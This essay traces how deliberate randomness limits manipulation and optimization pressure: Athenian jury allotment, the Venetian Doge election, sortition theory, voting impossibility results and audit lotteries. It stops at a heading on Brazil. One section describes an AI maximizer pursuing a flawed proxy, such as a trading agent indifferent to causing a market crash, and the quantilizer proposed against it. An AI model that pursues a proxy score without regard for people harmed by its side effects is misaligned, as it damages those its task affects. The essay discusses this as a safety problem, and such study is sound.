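# Deliberate randomness as a limit on optimization pressure, from institutional lotteries to quantilizers

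## What lotteries and quantilizers are meant to prevent

A lottery is a procedure that deliberately uses a random draw to decide at least part of an outcome. Institutions have used lotteries since antiquity to pick jurors and officials (a practice called sortition), to decide which young men go to war, and to hand out scarce goods such as land. One recurring reason is that it is hard to influence a random draw with bribes. More recently, some artificial intelligence researchers have proposed systems that pick at random among good options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. Both practices limit how hard anyone can push a decision towards a particular result, but it is not obvious that they do so for the same reason.

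### The Athenian courts

Athens in the fourth century BC is an early and well-documented case. Its courts had no professional judges. Bers and Lanni, in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*, describe panels of at least 201 ordinary citizens who heard both sides and voted by secret ballot the same day, without formal deliberation. There was no appeal. Anyone who could buy enough jurors could therefore buy the verdict. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, an account of the city's government traditionally attributed to Aristotle, the first person to escape conviction by bribing a jury was Anytus, a commander whom prosecutors blamed for the loss of Pylos.

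Over time the city changed how it assigned jurors to courts. In *Taming Chance*, two lectures on decisions by lot, the political theorist Jon Elster (1987) distinguishes three successive systems, all of which began by drawing 6,000 jurors for the year. At first each juror belonged to a single court all year, so a litigant could learn well ahead who might hear his case. Later, probably because of trouble with corrupt juries, officials split the 6,000 into panels and assigned the panels to courts by lot each morning. Later still they assigned the jurors individually, though Elster notes that they may have made this last change simply to get an odd number of jurors and avoid ties.

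Aristotle describes the final system in detail. Each juror had a boxwood ticket bearing his name and one of ten letters, and he dropped it into his tribe's chest for that letter. A magistrate drew one ticket from each chest, and the man whose ticket came out hung the rest on a bar. This job went by lot because a permanent ticket-hanger might tamper with the results. The magistrate then drew black and white dice to determine which of the men with tickets on the bars would serve. Each man chosen drew a counter marked with the letter of a court, showed it to the magistrate, and received a staff in that court's color, so that he would be noticed if he entered a different one. Further draws matched presiding magistrates to courts and picked the men who ran the water-clock and counted the votes. Aristotle says the purpose was to prevent anyone from gathering jurors of his own choosing in one court.

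The draw made bribing jurors expensive but not impossible. Lanni cites an estimate by the historian Mogens Hansen that the courts needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors on each day they sat. A man bribed in advance who got a seat that day therefore had only about one chance in three or four of landing in the right court of 500. To expect five friendly votes, a litigant would have had to bribe fifteen or twenty men who were already sure of a seat, and more if they were not, and any of them might talk. Mirhady (2006), in *Aristotle and the Law Courts*, also concludes, without giving numbers, that a great deal of the money would go to men who never sat on the case. He adds that in a close case a handful of bribed jurors could be enough.

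Bers and Lanni think the procedure was probably meant mainly to stop litigants from corrupting jurors, and that its impressive ceremony was a likely side effect. The story of Anytus is weak evidence of how common bribery was, let alone of how much the procedure reduced it.

### Proxies, gaming and optimization pressure

People can influence a decision crudely, by bribing whoever makes it, or more subtly, by manipulating the measure it relies on. Decision-makers can seldom observe what they are looking for, so they use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it.

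A traveler who wants a good dinner in an unfamiliar city might choose a restaurant by its star rating, using the rating as a proxy for the quality of the food. A restaurant that gives a free dessert for every five-star review games the proxy by raising its rating without improving its food. The more travelers rely on ratings, the more restaurants gain from doing this, and the less accurately ratings reflect the quality of the food. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which states that a measure becomes a worse guide to the thing measured once people use it as a target.

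Optimization pressure is the strength of the push towards whatever scores highest on some measure. The restaurants apply it when they chase stars, and the traveler applies it when she chooses among them. She applies little if she accepts any place above four stars, and a lot if she sorts every restaurant in the city by rating and takes the top one. In the second case, she may well end up at a place with only two reviews, both perfect, from customers who happened to be in a good mood. Searching that hard for a high score can lead her to an error in the score even when no restaurant has cheated.

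Suppose she instead draws at random from a pool of all the restaurants above four stars. A restaurant safely inside the pool gains nothing from another tenth of a star, and the place with two lucky reviews is only one of many where she might eat. But a restaurant at 3.9 stars still has every reason to keep handing out desserts, because the random draw doesn't reduce the pressure to get into the pool.

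### What a draw shuts out

Elster's general case for lotteries rests on incentives. If nobody knows who will do what, or who will get what and when, nobody has a reason to spend effort trying to influence the result. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to plan, so he thinks the net effect can be good or bad.

The argument doesn't depend on the candidates being equally good. Elster imagines that citizen X is known to be better qualified for an office than citizen Y. X might still be more dangerous with advance warning of the appointment than Y would be without it, because X would have had time to make arrangements. Similarly, an army that cares only about physical fitness, which is easy to measure, might still use a lottery, because a fitness test gives men who want to stay at home a reason to injure themselves. In both cases the institution can rank people, but it gives up some of the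 value of the ranking to avoid what people would do in response to it.

Fourteenth-century Florence shows both a benefit and a drawback of choosing officials by lot. Every three years or so, various bodies nominated several thousand men for office. A committee of 144 voted in secret on each name and approved those with a two-thirds majority. The approved names went into bags, and every two months officials drew the next government from them. No faction could buy the coming officeholders, because it didn't know who they would be. Elster contrasts this benefit with a complaint by Leonardo Bruni, writing in the early fifteenth century. Bruni granted that the draw had ended the struggles between competing candidates, but he objected that it put many unworthy men in office and removed a reason to behave well, since men who must stand openly for election look after their reputations.

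Elster concludes that under lotteries, as under the rotation of officials, the worst outcomes are better and the best outcomes are worse than in a system that lets officials form lasting ties with the people they govern. This is a good tradeoff where dishonesty is common, as he thinks it was in Florence, but a poor one where officials can mostly count on each other's public spirit.

Peter Stone's *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) makes the case for lotteries in terms of reasons instead of incentives. Stone argues that a lottery has a "sanitizing effect": it keeps bad reasons, such as favoritism or a bribe, from influencing a decision. It excludes good reasons too, such as merit and need. This argument applies to more cases than Elster's, because a lottery also excludes an official's unconscious prejudice, which may not depend on any incentive.

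The political theorist Oliver Dowlen, whose work Stone draws on, uses the term "blind break" for the part of the procedure that excludes reasons. People still decide who goes into the pool before the break and what the winners may do after it, and the draw protects neither stage. Florence, for example, later filled nearly half of each government from separate bags of names that the oligarchy had carefully selected from its own ranks. The draw from those bags was still random, but the oligarchy had already secured its share.

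Stone concedes that a lottery protects a decision only until the result of the draw is known. A critical review of *The Luck of the Draw* on the blog *Equality by Lot* argues that this is a problem for legislators chosen by lot, because they would sit for much longer than a jury, anyone could find them, and they would have no party or re-election to restrain them. The Athenians largely avoided this problem by drawing jurors and having them vote on the same day. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone (2013), in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, list the prevention of corruption among several benefits that advocates have claimed for random selection. They conclude that it contributes most when it selects citizens to act as impartial guardians of a democratic system, which sounds closer to a juror's work than a legislator's.

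### Unpredictable to whom?

Stone defines a lottery as a process whose outcome is unpredictable "given available information". That information may differ from person to person.

Elster's example is how Darius became king of Persia. He and his rivals agreed that the throne would go to the man whose horse neighed first when they met at an agreed place and day. Darius had his horse visit the place with a mare beforehand, and it neighed first. The contest looked like chance to his rivals. Elster suggests two ways to protect natural lotteries like this one from rigging. The parties can use an event that has already happened, so that nobody can influence it. And if one party picks the event, another should decide what each result means, much as one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a slice.

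Conversely, a procedure can be far from random and still defeat a briber. Elster reports that one Norwegian court numbers its cases in order of arrival and assigns them to three judges by final digit. This works as a lottery for practical purposes, even though nothing is drawn. It would presumably stop working if a lawyer could watch the register and time a filing to get a preferred judge.

The American draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970 failed in a different way, through poor mixing. In 1940 the serial numbers ran from 1 to 9,000, and none between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. By chance, that would happen less than once in 15 × 10⁴⁰ lotteries. This was seriously unfair, because men with different numbers did not have equal chances of going to war. But a man could exploit the bias only if he knew about it before the draw.

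Elster separates these two concerns when he discusses juries. Giving every citizen an equal chance of serving requires a truly random process. To prevent bribery, it is enough that nobody who could profit from it can know in advance who will serve, and the actual probabilities matter much less.

### The outsider and the decision-maker

So far the danger has mostly come from people who exploit a decision procedure for private ends it was never meant to serve. The briber in Athens and the restaurant with its desserts both do this from outside the decision. Elster also considers officials who use their discretion to reward friends or punish enemies. A draw restrains them by taking that discretion away.

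The traveler who took the top option on the list had a different problem. She made the choice herself and honestly, but she followed her own measure too far. Much of the worry about powerful AI systems has this form, with no bribery involved. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the option with the highest proxy score, and its designers may have left things they care about out of the score. *New paper* (2015) presents work by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. It gives the example of a maximizer told to win money on the stock market. If the score counts only money, the system has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

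The traditional case for lotteries may have little bearing on such an agent. Elster holds that in decisions without an opponent, a lottery is rarely if ever rationally required, and that incentive effects play only a minor role. His main exception is the medical trial. A researcher who hopes that a new drug will work may unconsciously give it to the healthier patients, and random assignment prevents this. Elster calls it almost a two-person problem, with one self that wants the truth and another that wants success. A maximizer need not have this conflict. It can apply its score without bias and still cause the crash, because the score itself is flawed.

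Taylor's proposed response is the quantilizer, an agent that starts from a base distribution of trusted probabilities over actions, such as how likely a competent person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score and draws at random from the top fraction *q* of that distribution. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so unless *q* is very small, an action the person would almost never take stays unlikely however high it scores.

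The Athenian lottery prevented bribery because a would-be briber did not know whom to pay. On Elster's account, the actual probabilities matter least when the aim is to stop bribery. A quantilizer has no briber to keep uninformed, so any safety it offers has to come from the actual probabilities of its actions. It is unclear whether one argument for randomness can address both bribery and the danger quantilizers are meant to prevent.

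## Choosing the Doge of Venice by lot and vote

Athens drew its jurors by lot to keep bribers away from them. From 1268 until it fell in 1797, the Republic of Venice chose its Doge, a head of state who served for life, through ten rounds that alternated between drawing lots and voting. Elster's argument about incentives is general, but the Venetian rules were precise enough for researchers to calculate how many voters a briber would have needed to buy.

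### The ten rounds

Every voter belonged to the Great Council, an assembly of male oligarchs, and was at least thirty years old. Each of the first nine rounds produced a group of voters, called a college, which then took part in the next round. Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, lists the steps:

| Round | Method | Result | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | College of 30, from the Great Council | – |
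| 2 | Lot | College of 9, from the 30 | – |
| 3 | Vote | College of 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | College of 12, from the 40 | – |
| 5 | Vote | College of 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | College of 9, from the 25 | – |
| 7 | Vote | College of 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | College of 11, from the 45 | – |
| 9 | Vote | College of 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The Doge | 25 of 41 |

*Venetian Elections and Lot-based Voting Rules*, by Walsh and Xia, describes some of the rules in more detail. In round three, four of the nine men nominated five people each and the other five nominated four each, and every nominee needed seven approvals. No college could include two members of the same family. Nobody who had sat in a college of nine, eleven or twelve could sit in the final forty-one, so the men who picked the final electors could not pick themselves. In the last round, each of the forty-one nominated a candidate.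 They considered the names in random order, and the first candidate to receive 25 approvals became Doge.

The usual explanation for combining lots and votes is that the lots made it impossible to predict who would sit in the final college, while the votes took account of what the electorate wanted. In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, the computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann point out that this explains only two rounds, one by lot and one by vote.

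Molinari finds that drawing lots can also reduce the incentive to buy votes. Suppose an assembly has two factions and can act only with a four-fifths majority. Suppose also that if neither side has enough votes, they negotiate, and each gets its way with a probability equal to its share of the seats. A minority's chance of getting its way then jumps from zero to about one in five once it holds just over 20% of the seats, because it can block the majority. Near that threshold, a few votes make a large difference and are worth buying. If the assembly instead draws a smaller college by lot and lets the college decide, the minority's chance rises smoothly with its size, with no jump at 20%.

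The large majorities that Venice required also protected minorities. In Molinari's model, a higher threshold always brings a minority's chance of winning closer to its share of the assembly, and never above it. Mowbray and Gollmann note that in every voting round but the last, the number of approvals required was three-quarters of the college, rounded up, so two or three smaller factions could never combine to outvote the largest one. They calculate that in an electorate of 480, a minority of 138 was more likely than not to force the majority to negotiate at some stage.

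### What a briber could buy

Mowbray and Gollmann calculate what share of the electorate a briber must corrupt to have a given chance of making his candidate Doge. In their model, bribed men approve only members of the candidate's faction in the early rounds and vote for the candidate himself in the last. They assume the worst case for the briber, in which everyone else unites behind a single rival.

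The outcome depends mostly on how many of the nine men drawn in round two support the briber. If seven or more do, they can fill the next college with his supporters, and his side keeps control to the end. If two or fewer do, his opponents have at least seven seats and can do the same. If he has between three and six, neither side can reach seven approvals alone, so they have to bargain. Mowbray and Gollmann assume that the two sides then split the next college roughly in proportion to their seats, so the later draws still matter. On that assumption, a side wins about 20% of the time with three of the nine seats, 39% with four, 61% with five and 80% with six.

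In a large electorate, the number of bribed men among the nine follows the binomial distribution. If *s* is the share of the electorate that the briber has corrupted, his chance of success is the sum, over *i* from 0 to 9, of

*aᵢ* × C(9, *i*) × *s*ⁱ × (1 − *s*)⁹⁻ⁱ

where C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* men from nine and *aᵢ* is the chance of winning with *i* of the nine seats.

Suppose he has corrupted 60% of the electorate. He gets at least seven of the nine seats about 23% of the time, which guarantees a win, and two or fewer about 2.5% of the time, which guarantees a loss. In the remaining 74% or so of cases the sides bargain, and he wins about 58% of those. Altogether he wins about 67% of the time. By symmetry, a briber who has corrupted 40% wins about 33% of the time.

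The table compares these chances with those under two simpler rules. Under the first, everyone votes and the majority's choice wins. Under the second, every voter puts a slip with a name on it in an urn, and the name on one randomly drawn slip wins.

| Share of electorate corrupted | Simple majority | One ballot drawn at random | Venetian procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 33% |
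| 60% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 93% |

The lotteries therefore made near-certain victory more expensive for a briber, but a smaller chance of winning cheaper. To be 90% sure of success in Venice, he would have had to corrupt about 77% of a large electorate, while just over half would be enough under simple majority. But if he could bribe only 40%, he had a one in three chance in Venice and none under simple majority. No rule compared here is best against every briber. Mowbray and Gollmann conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to deny small attackers an easy advantage or to hinder those who can corrupt a large part of the electorate.

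Their own interest is in computer networks that elect one machine to coordinate the rest. Many of the machines may share a security flaw, so a single virus could take over more than half of them. The attacker would then be certain to win a simple majority vote. A random element would give the uncorrupted machines some chance of winning.

The procedure also affected what size of faction was best for its members. Mowbray and Gollmann imagine that a new Doge divides a fixed reward among his supporters. Under simple majority, the best size is just over half the voters, because any further supporter takes a share of the reward without making victory more likely. If one random ballot decides, smaller factions are always slightly better for their members. Under the Venetian procedure with 480 voters, the best size is 357, or about three-quarters of the electorate. Supporters of a leading candidate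 thus had a reason to keep recruiting well after they had a majority. The drawback is that buying more votes also continued to improve a briber's chances after he had bought half of them.

### Why ten rounds?

Resistance to bribery does not explain the procedure's length. Mowbray and Gollmann found that each extra pair of rounds raised a minority's chances by less than the pair before, and that a twelve-round version would hardly have differed from the real one. They then designed a seven-round version that, for every faction size, matches the original to within 0.001 on both a minority's chance of winning and the share of voters a briber must corrupt.

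The Venetians probably had a practical reason for drawing thirty names and then nine of the thirty, when they could have drawn nine at once. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that 480 balls were hard to mix properly in an urn, and thirty were much easier. The American draft lottery of 1940 had the same problem with 9,000 numbers.

Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that much of the remaining complexity was "security theatre", the security writer Bruce Schneier's term for public actions that make people believe an organization takes security seriously but do not make anything more secure. The term is usually an insult, but they think the theatre did some good in Venice, because the long ritual let the oligarchs show one another that they took the choice seriously and would obey whoever won. It would also have reassured the city's trading partners. The historian Arthur Wolfson, whom Walsh and Xia quote,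 held the older view that the Venetians made the system so complicated to eliminate every possibility of corruption.

The seven-round version favors the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because it matches the original only in a model of two factions with fixed membership. Real electors could change their minds between rounds or form alliances around a second choice, and a longer procedure gave them more time to do so.

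It is also hard to tell how much the procedure contributed to Venice's stability. Genoa, a similar maritime republic, suffered repeated conflict and several times had to call in an outside authority to restore order. But as Molinari notes, Genoa also had stronger clans, which made cooperation harder. Molinari suggests that rules requiring wide agreement could provoke civil war in a city whose clans were hostile enough. Venice may have been able to use such a procedure because its factions already got along well enough.

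### Tactical voting and Gibbard's theorem

Voters can manipulate an election without bribery by misreporting their preferences, for example by supporting a candidate they dislike to block someone else. Walsh and Xia study how hard this becomes when a lottery first selects a fixed number of votes and an ordinary voting rule then picks the winner from those votes alone.

A voter who wants to gain from a false vote needs to know how it would change each candidate's chances. Walsh and Xia prove that for several voting rules it is NP-hard even to decide whether a candidate's chance exceeds a given figure, which means that no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large election. One of their proofs uses a knockout contest in which A faces B and the winner faces C. Votes carry different weights, as shareholders' votes do. They set up the electorate so that A can win only if the lottery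 draws one particular vote along with others whose combined weight exactly equals that vote's weight. If the others weigh less, A loses to B, and if they weigh more, A loses to C. To find out whether A has any chance, a manipulator must therefore find numbers in a list that add up to a given total, which is a well-known hard problem.

This is weak protection in practice. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which Walsh and Xia warn may be rare. The hardness also does little to stop bribery. Walsh and Xia show that if moving a candidate up on some ballots can never hurt him under the original rule, it can't hurt him when a lottery comes first either. A briber can therefore buy as many votes for his candidate as he can afford, without calculating anything.

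Walsh and Xia also distinguish manipulators who must commit to their votes before the draw from those who can change them afterwards. They construct a voting rule, which they admit is somewhat artificial, that makes manipulation NP-hard for a single manipulator who must commit in advance but computationally easy for manipulators who can wait for the draw.

The forty-one electors voted after the last draw of lots and could hold repeated ballots. At first they considered the candidates in turn. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an underdog, received 17 approvals in the ninth ballot and 26 in the tenth, which made him Doge. Mowbray and Gollmann report an allegation that his supporters had spent the earlier ballots voting for a man nobody wanted, which enticed other electors to vote for Foscari, and had then suddenly switched to Foscari themselves. He served for 34 years, longer than any other Doge.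 The Venetians later began voting on all the candidates at the same time, which gave electors less reason to vote tactically.

Removing the temptation entirely without using chance would have required letting one fixed voter decide every election. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this is true of any rule without chance under which any of three or more candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by lying.

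Gibbard extended this result in 1977 to rules that use chance. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) explains that if voters can never gain by lying under such a rule, it must be a random mixture of two types of rule. One type depends only on one voter's ballot, and the other only chooses between two fixed candidates. If the rule must also never elect a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate, it has to be a random dictatorship, which draws one voter by lot and elects that voter's favorite. If every voter is equally likely to be drawn, this is the rule in the third column of the table above.

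Voters can safely be honest under a random dictatorship because a ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, in which case the candidate named on it wins. But a candidate with 10% support wins one election in ten, even if all the other voters detest him. The rule also protects only against lying, not bribery. A briber with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning, which is better than he would get in Venice and much better than he would get under simple majority.

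The result also depends on voters having a strict order of preference. If the voter drawn is indifferent between two candidates, one method is to draw a second voter to choose between them, then a third if necessary. This still gives nobody a reason to lie, but another lottery may suit some voters better and none worse. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that every way of handling ties either has this flaw or can give voters a reason to lie.

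The Venetian procedure combined the opinions of many electors, so it was not a random dictatorship. Gibbard's theorem gives little reason to expect that it could have ruled out tactical voting when there were three or more serious candidates, and repeated ballots gave electors more chances to vote tactically.

### Who controls the draw?

So far we have assumed that the draws were fair. Mowbray and Gollmann think the easiest way to attack the procedure was probably through the person who drew the lots. At first an oligarch was appointed for the task, and he might well have had a favorite candidate. In 1328 the Venetians gave the job to a boy, called the *balotino*. On election day the youngest member of the inner council of state prayed at St Mark's Basilica, and the first boy he saw afterwards drew the lots.

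This replaced one weakness with another. Everyone knew where and when the councilor would finish praying, so a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and released him at the right moment. Mowbray and Gollmann describe no case of this happening. They suggest that several oligarchs should have picked the place together at the last minute, and that any oligarch should have been allowed to object to a boy who seemed biased. Their proposal resembles Elster's remedy for natural lotteries, since it divides control of the draw among people who don't trust one another.

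Computers can divide that control more thoroughly. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) proposes a way to run a random dictatorship without an official draw. Each of *n* voters submits a whole number along with a vote. The rule adds up the numbers, divides by *n* and uses the remainder to pick the voter who decides. If at least one voter chooses a number uniformly at random, and nobody else can see it in time to respond, every remainder is equally likely whatever the others submit. Unlike an official draw, this rule doesn't make sincere voting the best strategy in all circumstances. But it has an equilibrium in which at least two voters choose their numbers at random, everyone votes sincerely, and nobody can gain by acting differently alone.

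Even a fair draw can choose only from the people in its pool. The 75 Doges elected under the 1268 procedure had only 44 surnames between them. Seventy came from families that already had a seat on the Great Council in 1297, and more than a third came from thirteen of the city's founding families. This concentration may not be entirely a failure of the lottery, because the office was expensive and not always desirable. The Doge had to pay state expenses from his own pocket, and strict laws kept him from profiting from his position.

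The procedure has a better record on direct inheritance, but it may not explain much of the improvement. Before 1268, seven of 43 Doges came from the previous Doge's family, compared with two of 75 afterwards. But the Venetians had already stopped letting Doges appoint a co-regent, in effect a chosen successor, in the middle of the eleventh century, and no Doge came from his predecessor's family between then and 1268.

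The votes may also have undone some of what the lots did. Mowbray and Gollmann simulated an electorate in which each oligarch had a randomly chosen list of ten preferred candidates, and each college elected the men whose lists were most like its own. In each of three experiments, they kept the lists fixed and ran the election 10,000 times with different draws. One candidate in each experiment won 2,000 to 2,500 times, despite starting with only a small advantage. Colleges that choose people like themselves can apparently turn slight popularity into a large lead, even with four rounds of lots after the first.

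Modern citizens' assemblies, which draw ordinary people by lot to discuss public questions, are vulnerable at the same stage. Organizers use volunteers' own reports of characteristics such as age and education to draw an assembly that resembles the population, so a volunteer can lie to look like someone the organizers need. According to *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), Flanigan and colleagues showed earlier that under two existing selection methods, volunteers who lie can raise their chance of selection by almost 100 percentage points as the pool grows, from near zero to near certainty.

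The paper proposes a maximum-entropy method, which keeps the draw as random as the requirements allow. Under assumptions equivalent to those of the earlier work, this method is as hard to manipulate as possible on three measures: how much liars can raise their own chances of selection, how much they can lower other people's, and how many seats they can expect to take for a group they favor. The extra randomness limits the effect of lying but doesn't correct false reports.

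### Do leaders chosen partly by lot behave better?

Some advocates of lotteries claim that they also curb arrogance in office, because someone who wins a hard competition may come to feel superior and entitled, while someone who knows that luck played a part will be more modest. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tested this in a laboratory. They borrowed their design from the University of Basel, where powerful families had long interfered with the appointment of professors. From 1718 the university narrowed the candidates for a post to no more than three and then drew one by lot.

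The experiment involved 864 students in Zurich, in groups of six. Everyone took a test of 30 general-knowledge questions. In 48 groups the person with the highest score became leader. In another 48 a lottery picked the leader from all six members, and in the last 48 it picked from the three highest scorers. The leader then chose one of four ways to divide money within the group:

| Option | Leader receives | Each of the five others receives |
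|---|---|---|
| Equal | 210 | 210 |
| Default | 220 | 190 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 |

The more the leader took, the smaller the group's total payoff. The equal split paid the group 1,260 units, with each unit worth about 11 US cents, and the very selfish split paid 420.

Berger and colleagues define hubris as the abuse of power by overconfident people, so they looked mainly at leaders who had overestimated their own test scores. Among these, 11 of the 28 chosen by competition took one of the two selfish options, compared with 3 of the 25 chosen by lot from the top three, a statistically significant difference. A second experiment suggests that the competitive leaders were not just taking what others thought they had earned. The researchers asked 168 new participants which split was most appropriate, and only 4 of the 56 who judged the competitive method named a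 selfish one.

The effect is much weaker when all the leaders are included. Fifteen of the 48 leaders chosen by competition made a selfish choice, as did 14 of the 48 chosen purely by lot and 13 of the 48 chosen by the mixed method. Compared with competition, the mixed method led to fewer selfish choices among overconfident leaders but more among the rest (10 of 23, compared with 4 of 20). Berger and colleagues consider the behavior of underconfident leaders inconclusive and outside their question, but it matters just as much to an organization deciding how to choose its leaders.

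The results for pure lottery are another problem for their explanation. If knowing about luck makes overconfident people modest, leaders chosen purely by lot should have been at least as modest as those in the mixed group. Yet 6 of the 17 overconfident leaders in the lottery group were selfish, close to the rate under competition. Berger and colleagues suggest that some low scorers took advantage of their good fortune. The method of selection may also have influenced who counted as overconfident, because the researchers asked leaders to estimate their scores after telling them that they had been chosen.

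The lottery did produce clearly less competent leaders. Leaders chosen by competition had answered 15.5 questions correctly on average, compared with 12.1 for the mixed method and 11.8 for pure lottery. Drawing the leader by lot from the top three therefore lost most of the benefit of testing, at least in groups as small as six. The experiment also used students and lasted less than an hour, so it is weak evidence of how years in power would affect a chief executive or a Doge.

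### Influence after the draw

In Venice a briber could learn early whom to pay, because only nine men remained after round two. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that a faction of at least 43 men from different families could control every later round if it held seven of those nine seats. Buying a few of the nine after the draw would have been far cheaper than buying hundreds of voters before it. The procedure's resistance to bribery therefore depended on how much time and access a briber had between rounds, which the calculation leaves out.

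The political theorist Bagg builds a proposal around this danger in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*. He argues that wealthy interests can capture ordinary officials through influence over who gets the job, through career rewards such as a well-paid later position in the industry an official regulates, and through assumptions that most of the political class shares. Random selection blocks the first directly. It weakens the other two if the people selected are ordinary citizens who serve briefly and then go home.

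For that reason Bagg opposes legislatures chosen by lot. Lawmaking is open-ended, and even gifted citizens would need years of training to judge every issue independently. By then they would have careers and connections much like those of elected politicians. Shorter terms would make them depend more on the staff who explain the issues, and powerful interests would then try to capture the staff. If each panel handled a single issue, someone else would still have to decide which issues deserved money and attention, probably out of public view.

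His alternative is the citizen oversight jury, which would sit for a few days or weeks to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the officials behind a decision had favored a private interest at the public's expense. Advocates for each side would present the evidence, as in a trial, so the jurors would not depend on supposedly neutral experts. For a defense contract, the law might require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the company had manipulated the officials, while for a large merger, showing some harm to the public might be enough. The jury could overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review.

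Bagg accepts that someone could still bribe or threaten the jurors. He replies that these methods are cruder and easier to police than the promise of a future job, and that courts already protect trial jurors with anonymity and monitoring after the trial. This is plausible for a jury that sits for a week. He is perhaps too confident in saying that the simplicity and transparency of lotteries make cheating in the draw especially difficult. Venice had to change who drew its lots, and even then a trained boy could still have cheated.

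Bagg also grants that the legislature that sets up the juries might bias their design, though he says the same is true of any oversight body. The objection he takes most seriously is that every new body with the power to block decisions makes reform harder and favors the status quo. For example, a company that wanted to stop a new regulation could accuse the regulators of favoring its competitors and ask for a jury. In response, Bagg proposes experimenting cautiously and judging each kind of jury separately.

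## Random audits and randomly assigned auditors

Bagg wants randomly chosen citizens to review what officials have done. Governments already use lotteries for a similar purpose, to choose which officials or companies to audit. The lottery determines only whom the auditors examine, and the consequences depend on what they find.

This kind of random check sacrifices less than a random decision. Florence lost some competence by drawing its officials by lot, but a tax office loses very little by auditing a random firm, since an honest firm passes and carries on. However, a random audit discourages theft only if the auditors would find it and someone would then punish the thief, whereas the Athenian draw could defeat a briber whom nobody ever detected.

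### The inspection game

Game theorists call the basic model the inspection game. Suppose a firm gains *g* by cheating and pays a fine *f* if an inspector audits it. If the chance of an audit is *p*, the firm gains *g* − *pf* on average by cheating, so cheating stops being profitable once *p* is at least *g*/*f*.

Suppose 1,000 firms can each gain 10 by cheating, the fine is 100, and an inspector can carry out 100 audits. If the inspector draws the firms at random and gives no warning, each firm has a 10% chance of being audited. Its expected fine is 10, which cancels the gain, so none of the firms has a reason to cheat. If the inspector publishes the list of 100 firms in advance, those firms will behave, because each would lose 90 by cheating, but the other 900 can cheat safely. The random draw therefore deters ten times as many firms with the same number of audits and the same fine.

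The draw loses this advantage if audits are too rare. With only 50 audits, each firm faces an expected fine of 5, so all 1,000 gain by cheating, whereas a published list would deter 50. The inspector would do better to announce that only a particular 500 firms can be audited and then draw at random from those, which brings their odds back to 10%. Real firms differ in how much they gain from cheating, so compliance would probably fall more gradually as audits became rarer.

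Auditors also miss some cheating. If an auditor detects it with probability *d*, the audit rate has to be at least *g*/(*df*). An auditor who catches half of all cheats would need to visit 20% of the firms in the example. One who catches fewer than one in ten could not deter anybody, even by auditing every firm.

If every firm complies, audits cost money and find nothing, so the inspector is tempted to stop, and then firms start cheating again. Suppose an audit costs the inspector 2 and catching a cheat is worth 20. An inspector who decides afresh each time will audit only if at least 10% of firms are cheating, so the only stable outcome is for about 10% of them to cheat. The inspector can avoid this by committing to an audit rate in advance, for example by holding regular public draws.

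The exact odds mattered little in Elster's account of bribery, but in the inspection game they determine whether anyone cheats.

### Raising the odds to certainty in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested how much the odds of an audit matter in 608 villages on Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national program, typically about $8,800, more than an average village's annual budget. The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of these projects. Olken randomly selected areas containing 283 of the villages, and officials there learned before building began that the agency would definitely audit their projects. The other 325 villages kept the usual odds.

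To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug ten sample holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The team also surveyed local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material is lost even in honest construction, so the team built four short test roads to find out how much.

In villages with the usual odds of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard for the road alone, but it is when Olken includes related works such as culverts. The threat of an audit was probably enough to produce the effect, since most of these villages had not yet been audited when the engineers measured their roads, and those audited during construction did not do significantly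 better.

This is good evidence that audits deter theft, but we can learn little from it about randomness. The villages with less theft knew the auditors were coming, as did the firms on the published list. Only the comparison villages faced a random audit, with a 4% chance of being chosen, and they still lost more than a quarter of the money.

Nearly a fifth was still missing when audits were certain, and the reason may be that officials expected little punishment, which weakens deterrence in the inspection game. The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but most faults were procedural, such as incomplete receipts or a purchase without proper bids. These are suspicious but don't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Officials had more to fear from their neighbors, because the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Olken estimates that where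 the village head faced re-election within two years, certain audits brought missing spending down to about 6%.

Olken suggests that auditing 25% or 50% of projects might achieve most of the benefit at a much lower cost. He did not test this, but a later experiment in Brazil came close to doing so.

### Brazil's audit lottery

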